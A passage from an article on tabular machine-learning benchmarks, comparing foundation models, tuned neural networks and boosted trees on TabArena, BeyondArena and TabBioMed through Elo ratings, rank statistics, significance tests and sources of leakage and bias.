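| LimiX-2 | 1948 (1865–2076) | 1288 (1229–1348) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 (1794–1961) | 1377 (1337–1421) |
| TabFM | 1781 (1683–1883) | 1295 (1250–1350) |
| Causilo | 1780 (1731–1861) | 1325 (1292–1355) |
| Mitra-v2 | 1761 (1693–1853) | – |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1742 (1692–1810) | 1246 (1209–1287) |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1476 (1435–1519) | 1206 (1180–1230) |
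| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1411 (1384–1437) | 1143 (1117–1171) |

First place on TabArena is undecided. Kumo-Tabular leads LimiX-2 by 9 points, but their error ranges overlap almost completely. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) gives a similar lead and reports that Kumo-Tabular wins only 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2. Its higher rating comes from its results against other entries. Which model leads also depends on the measure used. Kumo-Tabular has the better average rank, 6.2 against 6.5, but LimiX-2 is closer to the best score on each dataset, with an average shortfall of 3.3% against 4.4%.

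The same applies to the group behind them, TabFM, Causilo, Mitra-v2 and EXAONE-Tabular, which lie within 40 points of each other and whose ranges all overlap. TabFM and Causilo are less than one point apart. In November 2026, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) described its model as leading the single models on TabArena, but the October leaderboard ranks the model ninth. Mitra-v2's range ends just below those of Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, so it probably does trail those two, but whether it ranks above or below TabFM or Causilo is not established.

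By a rough calculation, a learner must beat a rival on at least 33 of 51 datasets for a sign test to be significant at the 5% level. That share of wins corresponds to an Elo gap of about 105 points. No two adjacent entries in the first twelve are that far apart. *TabPFN-3.5* reports an 84-point lead over TabFM, which corresponds to about 32 wins out of 51. Two equally good learners would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

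Comparing two models directly can show a difference that their ratings leave uncertain. TabAbax is rated only 50 points above the older TabPFN-3, and their ranges overlap. But TabAbax beats TabPFN-3 on 70% of the datasets, or about 36 of 51, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A developer who wants to show an improvement over one earlier model should therefore report the paired results as well as the ratings.

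Some gaps are much larger than the noise. The nineteen highest entries all have ranges entirely above that of tuned and ensembled LightGBM, the best boosted-tree entry. Kumo-Tabular leads RealMLP, the best conventional neural network, by 482 points, which corresponds to winning on about 94% of datasets.

### Whether the order carries over to other data

On BeyondArena's classification datasets, the leading foundation models remain ahead of the tuned networks and trees, but by a smaller margin. Kumo-Tabular's lead over RealMLP corresponds to winning on about 76% of datasets. The order of the foundation models also changes, with LimiX-2 dropping from second place to eighth. Its range now ends just below Kumo-Tabular's. LimiX-2 has an average rank of 13.0, but its harmonic mean rank, which gives most weight to very good results and little to bad ones, is 3.4, the second best on the leaderboard,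 so it is evidently near the top on many datasets and far down on others.

The advantage also depends on the kind of data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena in June with 11 models, found that openly available foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, where all rows from one group, such as a patient, must fall on the same side of a split. Only 25 random settings were tried for each traditional method, compared with 200 in TabArena, so more tuning might have widened their lead. Most leading entries in the October table are newer than the BeyondArena comparison.

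TabBioMed is a more independent check, although it does not include the newest leading models either. Among the 21 models that can run on all its task types, TabICLv2, a foundation model, has the best mean rank, 8.01, and LightGBM is tenth with 10.03. The top ten are five foundation models, two neural networks and three tree-based learners, and Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. Under the Nemenyi test, the critical difference would be about 3.2 ranks, so even ElasticNet, a linear model in fourteenth place, would not differ significantly from TabICLv2.

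Three ways of summarising the same results also give three different winners, all of them foundation models. TabICLv2 has the best mean rank, TabDPT the best mean normalised score, and RealTabPFNv2.5 the highest Elo rating after tuning. In TabArena, the tuned RealTabPFNv2.5 leads the tuned TabM by 155 Elo points, which corresponds to winning on 71% of datasets. On the biomedical data, TabM's mean rank is only 0.1 places worse than RealTabPFNv2.5's.

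The design of TabBioMed may hide some real differences. A dataset of 500 examples normally gets five-fold cross-validation, which tests on every example, while one of 501 normally gets a single split with about 75 test examples. At 84% accuracy, this raises the binomial standard deviation from 1.6 to 4.2 points, so the noisiest results come from datasets just above 500 examples.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also divided the 78 classification datasets into four groups by how many examples and features they have. TabICLv2 led both groups with few features, RealTabPFNv2.5 led the group with few examples and many features, and iLTM led the group with many examples and many features. Each group has only 18 to 21 datasets, and even with 21, a learner would have to beat a rival on 16 to pass a sign test, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points. These results are a reason to try a group's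 leading model on a similar table, but they do not establish which model is best for each kind of data.

### Families and first place

A claim about a family of models can be true even when no single member holds first place. On TabBioMed, at least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 of the 94 datasets. This count needs a baseline, because a family with more members has more chances to appear in the top five. The last column below shows on how many datasets each family would have a model in the top five if those five were drawn at random from the 21 models.

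| Family | Models | Datasets with a member in the top five | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 5 | 88 | 74 |
| Tree-based learners | 6 | 57 | 80 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 48 | 54 |
| Simple baselines | 7 | 41 | 85 |

Only the foundation models appear on more datasets than expected by chance. The simple baselines appear on 41, well below the 85 expected by chance. The neural networks' count is low partly because Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues included a basic network alongside TabM and RealMLP.

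The family result also holds when failures are handled differently. The two TabPFNv2.5 versions did not finish on ten or eleven datasets, and the Elo analysis gave each missing result the score of a default random forest. When Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues used only the 79 datasets with complete results, the same nine models remained at the top. This result and the wide gaps on TabArena make the lead of foundation models on small and medium tables the best-supported current conclusion about model families. The size of that lead varies greatly with the data.

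Conclusions about families of learners still go out of date. In 2025, TabArena supported a tie between ensembled neural networks and boosted trees, with foundation models ahead only on small datasets. That tie still looks right for the learners it covered, since TabM and LightGBM are 12 points apart on the October leaderboard, but it no longer describes the best available methods.

### What variance cannot reveal

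All the error ranges above assume that the datasets and test procedures are sound. Leakage, where the training data contain information about the test answers that would not be available in practice, can raise accuracy by a similar amount in every fold, so the scores are close together but wrong. Random splits cause this problem when a table follows events over time or contains several rows per person. Among the candidate datasets that met all of TabArena's other criteria, Erickson and colleagues found a random split suitable for 51 and unsuitable for 68.

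Foundation models add another source of leakage, because their pretraining data may include public benchmark tables. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that 15 of their tasks needed an audit for such overlaps. Models such as TabAbax, which are pretrained only on artificial tables, avoid this problem. Their developers can still choose designs based on results from the same 51 TabArena datasets, which would favour designs that happen to suit those datasets.

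Duplicates make a suite look more informative than it is. Erickson and colleagues set aside 254 datasets as alternative versions of others, and 180 of these came from two collections of mathematical formulas. Suppose a suite of 100 datasets contains 60 versions of one task, and the true difference between two learners is the same on all 60. The suite is then only about as informative as three independent datasets for estimating how the learners compare across tasks. A standard error that treats all 100 datasets as independent would be far too small.

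Small public datasets are also unrepresentative of the small tables that people use today. Erickson and colleagues found that only four of 142 very small datasets with a known publication date were from after 2010. Many seem to come from textbooks and tutorials. At least 16 of the datasets they examined were images of handwritten digits or letters in table form, and people would no longer choose a tabular learner to recognize these. More cross-validation would compare learners more precisely on these datasets, but few people need to classify such tables.

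Unequal treatment of the learners also does not show up in the variance, because repeating the splits would reproduce any handicap each time. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues replaced categories with whole numbers and missing values with zero for every classifier. They acknowledged that the numbering could strongly affect learners that rely on distances, such as nearest neighbours. TabBioMed gives every learner the same tuning time, so a slow learner may try far fewer settings than a fast one.

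Many benchmark designers have also built some of the learners they compare. The TabArena team includes developers of RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2, and the TabBioMed team includes developers of iLTM, as both papers disclose. People usually know best how to tune their own software, which could give their learners an advantage, though this does not show that either comparison is biased. The TabArena team reduces this risk by working with the developers of most other learners on their search ranges, and by publishing its code and predictions so that others can rerun the comparison.
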